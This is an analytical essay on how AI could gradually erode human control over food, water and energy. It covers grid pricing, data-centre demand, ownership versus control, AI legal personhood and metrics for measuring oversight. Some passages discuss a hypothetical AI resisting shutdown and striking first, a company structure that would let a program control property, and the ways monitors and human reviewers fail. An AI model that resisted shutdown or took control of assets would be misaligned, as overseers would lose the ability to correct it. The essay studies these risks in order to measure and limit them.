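A formula on ERCOT's computers raised the wholesale price as spare capacity shrank. During blackouts, the price should have reached the legal cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, but at times that day it was as low as about $1,200. ERCOT was holding some power in reserve to keep the grid stable and believed the formula responded to those reserves as if the blackouts had ended. The state's Public Utility Commission ordered a correction that evening, and ERCOT manually entered a value that raised the price to $9,000.

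The Supreme Court of Texas' staff summary of *Pub. Util. Comm'n of Tex. v. Luminant Energy Co.* attributes the power shortage partly to the pricing formula. The court's opinion gives little support for this, because the plants had frozen and the blackouts had started before the commission learned of the low prices. A higher price could not thaw the plants, although it could give generators a reason to produce more and factories a reason to use less.

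ERCOT stopped ordering power cuts just before midnight on 17 February but kept the override in place, with the price at the cap, until the morning of 19 February. The market's independent monitor, Potomac Economics, put the cost of those extra 32 hours at $16 billion. That is a gross figure, and some companies both bought and sold electricity. Luminant, which did both, says it still lost a net $1 billion on the electricity it bought at $9,000. Its parent company, Vistra, lost at least $1.6 billion in the storm, partly because of what it paid for gas, according to The Texas Tribune (2023).

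The cold did households the most harm. The state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, mostly from hypothermia. A minority of households also paid the wholesale price of electricity directly, through retailers such as Griddy. When that price was at its cap, a home using 50 kilowatt-hours a day would have owed $450 a day.

All three commissioners later resigned. A state appeals court ruled in 2023 that they had exceeded their authority, but the state's supreme court upheld their pricing orders in 2024, more than three years after the storm. The governor had appointed the commissioners who set the price, and people who had no part in the decision paid for it. But the shortage came mainly from equipment that owners had not protected against the cold and that regulators had not required them to protect, though both had the power to act before the storm.

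### Decades of automation without general shortages

Automated decisions probably don't cause shortages by themselves, since there should be plenty of evidence by now if they did. Protective relays and dispatch software have run power grids for decades, and the drugstore chain dm said in 2006 that it had automated nearly all its orders. Rich countries have had blackouts and empty shelves in that time, but no lasting general shortage of food or power.

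This record supports automation only under past conditions, when the companies using the software earned their money from households and customers could complain to a regulator if the supply failed. It does not cover the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which companies and governments depend far less on households.

### From less influence to less food

Kulveit and colleagues describe two main ways people could run short of basic goods in a rich economy. In the first, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. This works like the rice market, with AI operations in place of the factory workers. The economy could produce more overall while basic goods became too expensive for many people. If AI systems also used the resources more productively, owners would have another reason to divert those resources from people.

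The second route is neglect. As households' share of spending shrinks, companies could stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that serve households. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen gradually and unevenly, starting with higher prices for goods that take a lot of resources to produce. Some necessities might eventually become unavailable, even while entertainment is cheap and abundant.

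Fixed costs could speed up the neglect. If a water network costs $10 million a year to maintain and has 50,000 customers, each pays $200 a year. If 20,000 leave or can't pay, the bill for each remaining customer rises to $333, which drives away more customers or tempts the owner to skip repairs. Flint had a similar problem without any AI. Ambrose said its users paid some of the highest rates in Michigan because the system was old and had lost customers, and the city chose the river as its water source to save money.

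Kulveit and colleagues add a third possibility, that people lose any meaningful part in economic decisions. They compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Because the cattle are still fed, the comparison describes a loss of control without a shortage. A shortage could still follow if whoever is in charge has no reason to keep supplying people.

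### Are data centres outbidding households?

The best place to look for early signs of outbidding is PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., where data centres are growing fast. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, at a price set by auction. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year and $329.17 for the year starting in June 2026. If its supplier passed on the whole cost, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $32 for the first year and $360 for the third.

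Data centres explain much of the increase. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2025–26 auction. That estimate includes data centres that PJM expected but that were not yet running, so households were partly paying for forecast demand.

This resembles the rice market, since new buyers have raised the price for everyone else. But the extra $328 a year is about 0.5 per cent of a $60,000 income and 2 per cent of a $15,000 income. It could put a poor family behind on its bills, and some families will lose their supply that way. This is still much less severe than the situation of Sen's labourer, whose whole wage no longer buys enough food.

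Elected officials can also still influence the result. After Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to federal regulators, PJM agreed to a temporary cap on the auction price. Without it, the price for 2026–27 would have been about $389. In July 2025 Ohio's regulators ordered large new data centres in one utility's area to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, so that other customers don't pay for unused lines. But a price cap can discourage investment in new plants. In December 2025 PJM's auction for 2027–28 secured 6.6 gigawatts less than its reliability target. The shortfall makes power cuts more likely in an emergency, but it does not mean that households will go without power.

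New demand can even make electricity cheaper. Ryan Wiser, Eric O'Shaughnessy, Galen Barbose and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, found that growth in demand tended to lower average retail prices in American states between 2019 and 2024. The likely reason is that fixed costs were spread over more sales. If a grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents. A data centre that increases sales by a quarter cuts that to 8 cents if the grid has spare capacity, but raises it to 12 cents if the grid needs new lines costing another $50 million a year. The study period ended before PJM's prices jumped, so the finding may not hold where spare capacity has run out.

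The evidence on water and land is weaker. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that American data centres used 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, less than public water systems withdraw in half a day. Data centres can take a much larger share of local supplies. In 2021 Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water supplied by The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. There appears to be no national estimate of how much data centres add to household water bills. A thousand campuses of 1,000 acres each would cover an area equal to about 0.1 per cent of American farmland.

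The buyers are companies with human owners and managers, and most of their revenue comes from human customers and the firms that serve them, so none of this shows AI systems competing with people on their own behalf. The data show that AI's demand can raise household bills, but not that AI has reduced people's incomes or political influence. For outbidding to cause a shortage, household incomes would have to fall far behind the price of necessities, and governments would have to fail to make up the difference.

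The closest example of neglect comes from outside food, water and energy. In December 2025 the American chipmaker Micron said it would stop selling computer memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger, faster-growing customers as AI data centres drove up demand. People don't need computer memory to survive, and no large supplier of food, water or household electricity appears to have made the same choice.

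## Would human ownership be enough if AI systems made the decisions?

People still own the data centres that have pushed up electricity prices, through companies and funds. They also own nearly all the farms and power plants that governments don't. If people kept those assets, they might live well on the income while AI systems made every decision. But having a say in how a waterworks runs takes much more power over it than drawing an income from it does, and the arguments for relying on ownership are much stronger for income than for control.

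### The case for relying on ownership

A retired farmer in Iowa might lease 100 hectares to a company whose software decides what to plant and when to harvest. She has no operational control, but she collects the rent, and when the lease ends she can choose another tenant or sell the land. If she also owned the farming company, she could dismiss its managers or replace the software.

Property law already protects many people who cannot manage what they own. If a child inherits shares in a power company, a trustee manages them for her, and a court can remove a trustee who steals.

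It is harder to explain why AI systems, or the people who control them, would keep respecting the property of people they no longer needed. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that advanced machines would need contracts and property law to deal with one another. If they seized the farmer's land, other owners, including machines, would have reason to fear losing their own property. This fear would protect the farmer less if everyone could be sure that only human property was at risk.

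Trammell and Ho (2026) make a similar point about taxes in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a paper for the research institute Epoch AI about a world where AI and robots can do people's jobs. Nearly every developed country already supports many elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour earns little. When one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their own taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Trammell and Ho see no fundamental reason why these arrangements could not continue after most labour has lost its value. The precedent is imperfect, because today's pensioners can vote and the workers who support them expect to retire one day.

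Better AI could also solve the old problem of managers who serve themselves. If engineers could build systems that reliably did what their owners wanted, the farmer would not need to understand modern farming, because her software could apply that knowledge and give her accurate reports. This is probably the best argument for ownership, but it assumes that engineers can build such systems, and the possibility that they can't is what worries people most about advanced AI.

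### How much control comes with a share?

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing wealth by how much control each gives people over capital, meaning the equipment, buildings and companies that produce income. They leave aside how governments would raise the money. The last column applies their ranking to a power company.

| Proposal | What people receive | What they could do about the power company |
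|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Vote for politicians who tax and regulate it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from shares the state owns | Vote for politicians who control the state's shares |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Vote the shares, and collect dividends even if it moves abroad |
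| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment they can shut down | Switch off a generator |

The order is only approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic state with a large block of shares might influence a company more than millions of citizens with a few shares each. Citizens might also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for cash or put them into funds that later collapsed. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would remove one of an owner's main powers.

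A kill switch would replace the leverage that workers now get from strikes. Trammell and Ho offer it as an extreme illustration and warn that implementing it badly would carry immense risks. It would also work poorly on a waterworks, because the people holding the switches need the water. They could more credibly threaten to switch off a data centre they could live without.

### What happened to the landed aristocracy

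Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries, it had lost most of its political power, often peacefully. Human owners in an AI economy could lose their political power in the same way, for three reasons.

New kinds of capital may outgrow the old ones. Factories and railways earned far more than farmland, and many industrialists started with one small factory and reinvested its profits, without needing money from aristocrats. Today's owners could try to keep up by buying a share of every business, but index funds mostly hold established companies, and an AI-run business that funded its own growth might never sell shares to outside investors.

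Owners also lose some of the gains to people who know more about the new business. For example, a landowner might have two identical sites to let to two factories. One factory could pay $200,000 a year in rent and the other $120,000, but the landowner can't tell which is which. She earns the most by charging both $120,000, for a total of $240,000, because she would let only one site at $200,000. The owner of the more productive factory keeps $80,000 a year, which they can invest in land or machines of their own.

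The third reason is that managers know more than shareholders, which already limits owners' control of ordinary companies. AI managers could work faster than any board and run businesses that no director understood. Owners might then lose control of a company long before they lost their shares.

Many aristocrats' descendants are still rich, but many other aristocratic families lost their money through war, revolution or bad investments, and they are less likely to come to mind. Even the families that stayed rich mostly support the case that ownership would not be enough, because they kept an income but lost their power, much like people in the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

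### What a 1 per cent leak adds up to

Small losses can compound. If people start with all the world's capital and lose a fraction *ℓ* of their share in each round of investment, then after *n* rounds they hold:

share = (1 − *ℓ*)ⁿ

If people lose 1 per cent of what they hold each round, after 100 rounds they have 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of what they started with. If they lose half each round, as might happen in a period of rapid change, they have less than 1 per cent after seven rounds.

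The formula does not include the length of a round. If capital turns over once a decade, 100 rounds take a thousand years, which leaves plenty of time to change the law. If it turns over every month, 100 rounds take a little more than eight years.

People can also grow richer while their share of capital falls. If total capital grows by 5 per cent a round, it is about 131 times larger after 100 rounds, and people's 37 per cent is worth 48 times what they started with. That would buy a great deal of anything the economy can make more of. It would help less in buying farmland, because other bidders might have grown even richer.

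The calculation's most important assumption is that AI systems can own what people lose. The aristocrats lost part of their share of wealth to industrialists and workers, so people as a whole still owned everything. If AI systems can't own assets, the wealth that leaks from some people goes to others, such as a company's founders. Inequality might become extreme, but people would still own all the capital.

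It also assumes that nobody recovers the loss. Suppose that in every round a government takes 1 per cent of the capital that AI systems hold and gives it to people:

| Rounds | People's share without the tax (%) | People's share with the tax (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 91 |
| 50 | 61 | 68 |
| 100 | 37 | 57 |
| 200 | 13 | 51 |

With the tax, people's share never falls below half. If the tax recovers a fraction *r* each round, the share settles at *r* ÷ (*r* + *ℓ*), so a 3 per cent tax would keep it above 75 per cent. A modest tax would stop the decline, as long as the government could find the assets and was still willing to tax them. The outcome then depends on who controls the government, which a share register can't show.

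Finally, the formula assumes that human and AI capital grow equally fast. People have to spend part of their income on living costs, while software could reinvest nearly all of its income. If human wealth grew by 4 per cent a round and AI-held wealth by 5 per cent, the ratio of human to AI-held wealth would fall by about 1 per cent a round even without a leak.

### Can an AI system own a farm?

Owning land or suing over it generally requires legal personality, which means having rights and duties of one's own under the law. People and companies have it, but AI systems don't, and under current law they are the property of the companies that make them.

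Several American states have passed laws to prevent AI from being treated as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law saying that a "person" in its statutes does not include AI, software or any machine, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2025). HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that a similar bill passed Oklahoma's House 94 to 2 but stalled in the Senate.

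Lawmakers were mainly concerned with issues other than who will own the economy. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. The Utah Legislature (2024) barred legal personhood for AI, land and bodies of water in a single list. Washington's bill on legal personhood came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River.

The bans might not last. Legislatures can repeal them at any time, although The Regulatory Review criticises them for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. The Nonhuman Rights Project's court challenge to Utah's law was still pending in June 2026.

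Rules that require human owners may also be avoidable through companies. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that requires it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its last member. The program would then control the company and any farm it owned. A model law that many US states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 days without members, but two companies that owned each other might avoid this. No court appears to have tested the idea with an AI system.

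Idaho's ban might not stop such a scheme, because the company, not the program, would be the legal person. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) expressly preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. An Ohio bill comes closer to stopping it, because it would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). A human director could still sign whatever the program recommended.

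Some assets can be used without legal ownership. Software that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money whether or not the law recognises its right to, but the key would not let it register a farm or a water right in its own name.

These bans make it less likely that ownership will pass from people to AI systems, but they don't keep operational control with people, because none of them limits what AI systems may decide. A company in Utah could let software run every pump it owns without breaking the personhood law.

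### Could AI property rights make people safer?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein say they think keeping AI systems from owning anything could be dangerous. They consider future systems that are as capable as people and have goals their makers did not intend. A company would want to shut down or reprogram such a system, and the system would have reason to resist. Each side would then do best to disable the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

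Invented numbers can illustrate the problem. If people and an AI system leave each other alone, each gets 30. If one attacks first, it gets 50 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 10. Each side therefore gets more by attacking, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI system might then provide a cure for a disease in return for computing power. If years of such trade added 40 to each side's total, peace would be worth 70, while a surprise attack would still be worth 50. The right to hold property matters because an AI system that could not keep its earnings would have no reason to trade. They think a right not to be switched off would work less well, partly because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful.

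In the example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 10 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that conflict could still break out in many ways.

People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep some value even if AI were better at everything, because AI systems would save their time for more valuable work. But that value could be lower than the cost of the food and water a worker needs.

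Their proposal would also make the leakage argument's main assumption true, since AI systems could keep what they earned. If they are right about the danger, the bans on AI personhood protect people's share of the capital at some risk to people's safety. Lawmakers might reduce the conflict by letting AI systems own money and computing power but not farmland or water rights. That would slow people's loss of the assets they need most, although AI systems could still buy the food and water those assets supply.

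### Are land, water and grids different?

Landowners' share of wealth fell in the Industrial Revolution because other people built new capital. But nobody can build a new aquifer, and little new farmland can be created. A farmer who owns 100 of a district's 1,000 hectares still has a tenth of its land however many data centres other people build. She loses that share only if she sells, defaults on a debt or has the land taken from her. Scarcity can also make an owner richer, as it did for the Duke of Westminster's family, whose estate includes much of Mayfair in central London.

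She might still sell. If her land earns $500 a hectare in rent each year and a buyer offers $50,000 a hectare, the price equals a hundred years' rent. Each owner could sensibly accept such an offer, but if they all did, the district would have no local landowners.

Grids are easier to replace than land. A large customer can generate its own power, as xAI does with gas turbines in Memphis, and leave other customers to pay for the wires. Grid owners could therefore lose influence to new capital, much as the aristocrats did.

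Land, water rights and grids are fixed in place, so their owners can't move them out of a government's reach. This makes them easy to tax, which helps to recover a leak, but also easy to seize. After 1945 Japan's government forced landlords to sell most of their rented farmland at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. Rosneft still has title to its German refinery stakes but can't direct the companies that hold them.

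Regulation gives people another protection. A buyer can't take over a Virginia utility without the state commission's approval, so even a well-funded AI company would need a public body's consent. But regulation also makes ownership a weaker defence. In Idaho, for example, the state's water director can order a farmer to stop pumping even if the farmer has a valid water right.

The leakage argument is therefore weaker for grids than for software companies, and weaker still for farmland and water rights. The argument about managers applies to all of them. An irrigation district, for example, can own its water outright and still depend on a program's forecast of how much the river will supply in August.

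### What would count as evidence?

The view that human ownership is enough would have more support if AI systems followed owners' instructions even when doing so lost money, especially if this happened many times. For example, the owners of a water company might tell its software to keep a tenth of the reservoir for droughts, at a cost of $1 million a year in lost sales. If the water stayed in the reservoir, and the owners could replace the software without interrupting supply, their ownership would still give them real control.

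Beneficial-ownership records that ended at a program instead of a person would support the leakage argument. If companies with such records held 0.2 per cent of a region's water rights one year and 1.2 per cent the next, the leak would be 1 percentage point a year. Investigators would first have to rule out people hiding behind the companies. They would also have to check how much the government was recovering in tax, and whether any court or legislature had begun to recognise AI systems as owners.

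Ownership records might stay the same and dividends might rise even as owners' instructions stopped having any effect. Ownership would then have protected people's income but not their control.

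## How can the measures be combined into one tracking system?

A tracking system has to cover who owns what, who makes decisions and who can stop a bad one, because ownership records can miss a loss of control. Six measures cover most of this, and their formulas are the same for food, water and energy.

| Measure | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership concentration | Sum of the squared percentage shares of all beneficial owners | HHI points |
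| Automated decision share | Decisions carried out without individual approval ÷ all decisions | % |
| Override share | Automated decisions that people change or block ÷ all automated decisions | % |
| Planted errors caught | Planted errors that staff stop in time ÷ all planted errors | % |
| Time available to intervene | Time when harm would begin − time when staff could first see the problem | Minutes |
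| Length of manual fallback | Time when service falls below an agreed level − time when the software goes off | Hours or days |

A decision that people only supervise, without having to approve it, still counts as automated.

The decisions to count and the likely data sources differ between the food, water and energy supply chains. The suggested update intervals below are shorter for decisions that software can take over within weeks and longer for ownership.

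For energy, the decisions to count are dispatch instructions:

| Measure | Possible source | Update | Public figures today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership concentration | Government surveys of utilities and power plants | Yearly | Partial |
| Automated decision share | System operators' instruction logs | Monthly | None known |
| Override share | System operators' instruction logs | Monthly | Partial, as in CAISO's reports on blocked instructions |
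| Planted errors caught | Control room drills | Quarterly | None known |
| Time available to intervene | Drills and incident reports | Yearly | Only after major failures, as in Spain |
| Length of manual fallback | Drills with the software off | Yearly | None known |

For water, they are changes to set points, such as a chlorine dose:

| Measure | Possible source | Update | Public figures today |
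|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership concentration | Lists of water systems, registers of water rights | Yearly | Partial |
| Automated decision share | SCADA logs | Monthly | None known |
| Override share | SCADA logs | Monthly | None known |
| Planted errors caught | False sensor readings in a simulator | Quarterly | None known |
| Time available to intervene | Drills, and the time water takes to reach the first homes | Yearly | None known |
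| Length of manual fallback | Drills with the software off | Yearly | None known |

For food, they are shops' orders and distributors' shipments:

| Measure | Possible source | Update | Public figures today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership concentration | Company accounts, market inquiries, land registers | Yearly | Partial |
| Automated decision share | Ordering software's records | Monthly | None known |
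| Override share | Ordering software's records | Monthly | One-off studies |
| Planted errors caught | False orders that testers cancel before packing | Quarterly | None known |
| Time available to intervene | Time stamps on orders and packing | Yearly | None known |
| Length of manual fallback | Drills and records of outages | Yearly | Only after outages, as at UNFI |

Of the eighteen entries, only four have regular public figures. All four are partial, and three of them are about ownership.

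Better logs could fill many of the gaps. Air traffic control systems already record every action controllers take, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), so complete records are practical even in a busy control room. But logs alone can't show whether staff had too little time to step in. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI affects the security of critical infrastructure, identifies this lack of time as a problem because AI systems can act faster than staff can check them.

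Planted-error tests of human staff are rare even at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures to test the AI monitors that check other AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has run, or at least published, a similar test of the people who act on the monitors' warnings. It suggests counting the flaws that both miss. If an automatic check at a waterworks stops 60 per cent of planted errors and staff catch 40 per cent of the rest, 24 per cent get through. A tracker should report the staff's catch rate separately, because a better automatic check could reduce the 24 per cent even if the staff had stopped looking.

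A utility without good logs could start with a simpler record, a list of the actions that AI systems may take with and without human approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a list as one of 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research, and it is among the easiest to start with. At a waterworks, the list might say that software can set the chlorine dose anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 milligrams per litre, and that an operator has to approve anything else. If the utility widened the range, the list would show the change before the software set a dose outside the old limits.

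### Two regions with the same override share

Suppose software in region A produces 10,000 dispatch instructions a day. Engineers approve 1,000 of them, and the other 9,000 go out without individual approval. Staff change or block 300 of the 9,000. Over three months, testers also plant 50 errors, which they leave out of the other counts, and staff catch 20 of them. Region B has the same figures, except that its staff catch 45 of the 50.

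| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision share | 90% | 90% |
| Override share | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Planted errors caught | 40% | 90% |
| Estimated bad automated instructions per day | 750 | 333 |
| Estimated bad automated instructions carried out | 450 | 33 |

Each estimate is the 300 overrides divided by the share of planted errors caught, under the same assumptions as the earlier example of a single supervisor.

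Staff in both regions let 8,700 automated instructions a day go ahead. In region B, nearly all of these are good, and the test shows that staff would probably notice bad ones. In region A, staff miss most errors, so their acceptance looks more like rubber-stamping. The override share is the same in both regions, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

These results are uncertain because they come from only 50 planted errors. Region A's true catch rate could plausibly be between 26 and 55 per cent, and region B's between 78 and 97 per cent. Even so, at least about 250 bad instructions a day would get through in region A, compared with at most 84 in region B.

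A change in the override share is just as ambiguous. A fall could reflect better software or worse supervision. Suppose the share falls to 1 per cent in both regions, or 90 overrides a day. If region B's staff still catch 90 per cent of planted errors, the software there now produces only about 100 bad instructions a day, and 10 get through. If region A's staff now catch only 10 per cent, the software there produces about 900, and 810 get through.

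An audit of past instructions can check these estimates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing how often people override a machine with how often it is known to be wrong. If a reviewer never overrides a machine that makes mistakes, they aren't really reviewing it. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing error rates under different levels of oversight. Suppose the audit found errors in 5 per cent of the instructions sent with an engineer's individual approval and in 5 per cent of those sent automatically. The approvals would then seem to achieve little, unless engineers were approving the hardest cases.

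*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases too. For example, the Chinese vending machine workers who could override the software freely sold less than those who could not override it at all.

### Five utilities, three software suppliers

Suppose a country has five utilities of equal size, each with a different owner. The HHI for ownership is 5 × 20², or 2,000. Three of the utilities buy their dispatch software from the same supplier, and the other two each use a different supplier. The suppliers' shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent, so the HHI by supplier is 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. That is as concentrated as a market with just over two equal firms, even though the utilities have five owners.

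A tracker should record who can change each program as well as who sold it. The largest supplier doesn't necessarily control 60 per cent of dispatch. If each utility sets its own limits and tests every update before installing it, the supplier has little say in which plants run, though a mistake in its code could still affect three utilities at once. If the supplier can change the software remotely, as some inverter makers can, it has much more control.

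The same calculation works for anything else that utilities share. If all three suppliers ran their software on one company's cloud servers, the HHI by cloud company would be 10,000. The three might also share a manual fallback. If each planned to call in the same contractor's engineers when its software failed, the plan would work for one utility but not for all three on the same day.

### Why AI adoption figures are not enough

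Asking companies whether they use AI is much easier than collecting any of the six measures, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that adoption figures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, many people would consider that a benefit, and programmers could still decide what the code should do. People may also choose to follow a program's advice, which *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes from disempowerment.

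A survey of AI adoption would count two waterworks the same if both use AI to set chlorine doses. But the operator at one may understand why the program raised the dose and be able to lower it again, while at the other, the only person who understood the program may have retired. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open research question how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from a harmful loss of human influence.

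One way to tell them apart is to test whether people can predict what a system will do. The forum post describes an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. That person isn't very powerful, because they don't know what the buttons do. At the waterworks, operators could write down the dose they expect the program to choose before seeing its choice. If they were close in 80 of 100 cases in January but only 45 of 100 in December, they would understand the program less well, although adoption had not changed. The program might also have become better than the operators, so the test should record which dose would have worked best.

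*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a similar step in everyday reviews, where people record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The share of cases where the two differ would show how often people had an independent view.

Interviews can show why people don't step in. For example, an operator may doubt that her manager would support her. Interviews can also uncover what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", which looks like human control but isn't. That paper suggests checking whether reviewers could change outcomes, how often they passed problems to someone more senior, and what they reported about near misses. A low number of formal complaints would be weak evidence that all is well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know how to complain or may fear the consequences,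 as some chicken growers did.

People's claims about their own control also need checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident in their supervision but missed defects without obvious signs, because they ran generic checks not designed to reveal them. An operator who says she is in control may be just as mistaken, so interviews work best alongside planted errors.

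### Choosing weights and thresholds

The six measures could also go into a single index, known to statisticians as a composite indicator. The standard guide is OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote with the European Commission's research centre. The usual method puts each measure on a common scale, gives it a weight and adds up the results:

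index = the sum of *w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ over all measures

Here *s*ᵢ is a utility's score on measure *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that measure, and the weights add up to 1.

The measures must first be put on the same scale, and this step can mislead. A common method gives the lowest value in the group a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1. Suppose the utilities in a group can run by hand for between one and nine days. A utility that can do so for three days scores (3 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.25. If the best utility increases its limit to 17 days, the three-day utility's score falls to 0.125, although it can still run by hand for three days.

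The OECD handbook says that weights are value judgements, whatever method produces them. It compares five ways of weighting a United Nations index of technology for 23 countries. Finland came first under all five, but Norway's rank varied from 5th to 16th. Equal weights are also a choice, and they would count ownership twice if a tracker had separate scores for the owners of land and of food companies but only one for manual fallback. The measures of time to intervene and of planted errors caught also overlap, since staff with less time will catch fewer errors. However, the handbook advises against dropping a measure just because it is correlated with another, as the two may capture different things.

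Adding up scores also lets strength in one area hide weakness in another. In the handbook's example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures has the same average, 6, as one that scores 6 on all four. A water utility that scores 95 out of 100 on five measures and 5 on manual fallback has the same average, 80, as one that scores 80 on all six. Multiplying the six scores and taking the sixth root lowers the first utility's result to 58 and leaves the second at 80. This is better, but good scores still partly make up for a bad one, even though catching an error is of little use to an operator who has no other way to run the plant.

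Combining the measures into an index also requires assuming that a higher value of each one is either good or bad. A longer manual fallback is clearly better, but more automation isn't always worse, as Spain's change to voltage control showed.

Some measures have natural thresholds. Two days of manual fallback is too little if outages can last a week, and 15 minutes is too little if staff need 20 to respond. No similar reasoning shows whether automating 60 or 90 per cent of decisions is too much. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still have to work out at what point human influence becomes critically weak.

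A single limit on automation might not suit every program. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent.

Changes in several measures at once may be a better warning than one measure crossing a threshold. Chan and colleagues say that a rise in AI use for high-stakes decisions would be especially worrying if the number of defects in AI-produced work rose too. The equivalent on a grid would be that the share of decisions that are automated rises while the share of planted errors that are caught falls.

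### Gaming and commercial secrecy

A company may be able to improve its figures without improving its oversight. In region A, staff could change another 300 harmless instructions a day, which would double the override share to 6.7 per cent. An engineer could approve the 9,000 automated instructions in bulk and count each as individually approved, which would cut the automated decision share from 90 per cent to zero. Testers employed by the company could plant obvious errors or warn their colleagues, and managers could hold fallback drills on quiet Sundays with extra staff.

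Outside testers could prevent some of this by choosing which errors to use and when to run the tests. Recording how long each approval takes would help with the rest. An engineer who approves 9,000 instructions in an eight-hour shift has an average of 3.2 seconds for each, and regulators should not count that as individual approval.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep some figures secret. If a utility published how long it can run manually, attackers would know how long they had to keep its software off to cut the supply. A list of software suppliers would show them which program to attack to reach the most utilities. Chan and colleagues rate how sensitive each of their own measures is. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of them, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. If companies decide what to publish, those with good results may share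 them while others stay silent.

An industry total can conceal a company's poor result from the public and still let companies work out each other's results. The operators of regions A and B together caught 65 of 100 planted errors. The public can't tell from this total that region A did poorly, but region A's operator can subtract its own 20 and learn that region B's operator caught 45. With more companies, a regulator that knows each company's result could alert the public to a problem by publishing how many fell below a minimum standard, without naming them.

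### One index or several figures?

The OECD handbook describes two views on combining measures into a single index. Supporters hold that an index can capture something real and attracts attention from the media and politicians. Others prefer to stop at a set of separate figures, because the weights in any index are arbitrary. The handbook endorses neither view, but says that an index should be used to start a discussion. It also warns that an index can hide serious failings and lead to bad policy if it leaves out whatever is hard to measure.

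That warning applies strongly here, because an index made from today's regular figures would mostly measure ownership. It would have missed the change of control at the Schwedt refinery. Including the other measures would mean estimating the missing values, which two statisticians quoted in the handbook call "both seductive and dangerous".

Separate figures would also give better early warning than a single index. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. Two waterworks might both let software make every decision, but one can return to manual control within an hour and the other can't at all. The second is in much more danger, but it could get the same index score if it did better on ownership.

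The best argument for an index is that few people will read eighteen figures. A regulator could give them a single figure without using weights by publishing the share of customers whose utility meets every minimum standard. Suppose there are five utilities with equal numbers of customers. All five give staff enough time to intervene, four have a long enough manual fallback and three catch enough planted errors, but only two meet all three standards. The published figure would be 40 per cent. The standards would still be partly a matter of convention, but a long manual fallback could not make up for staff who miss most errors.
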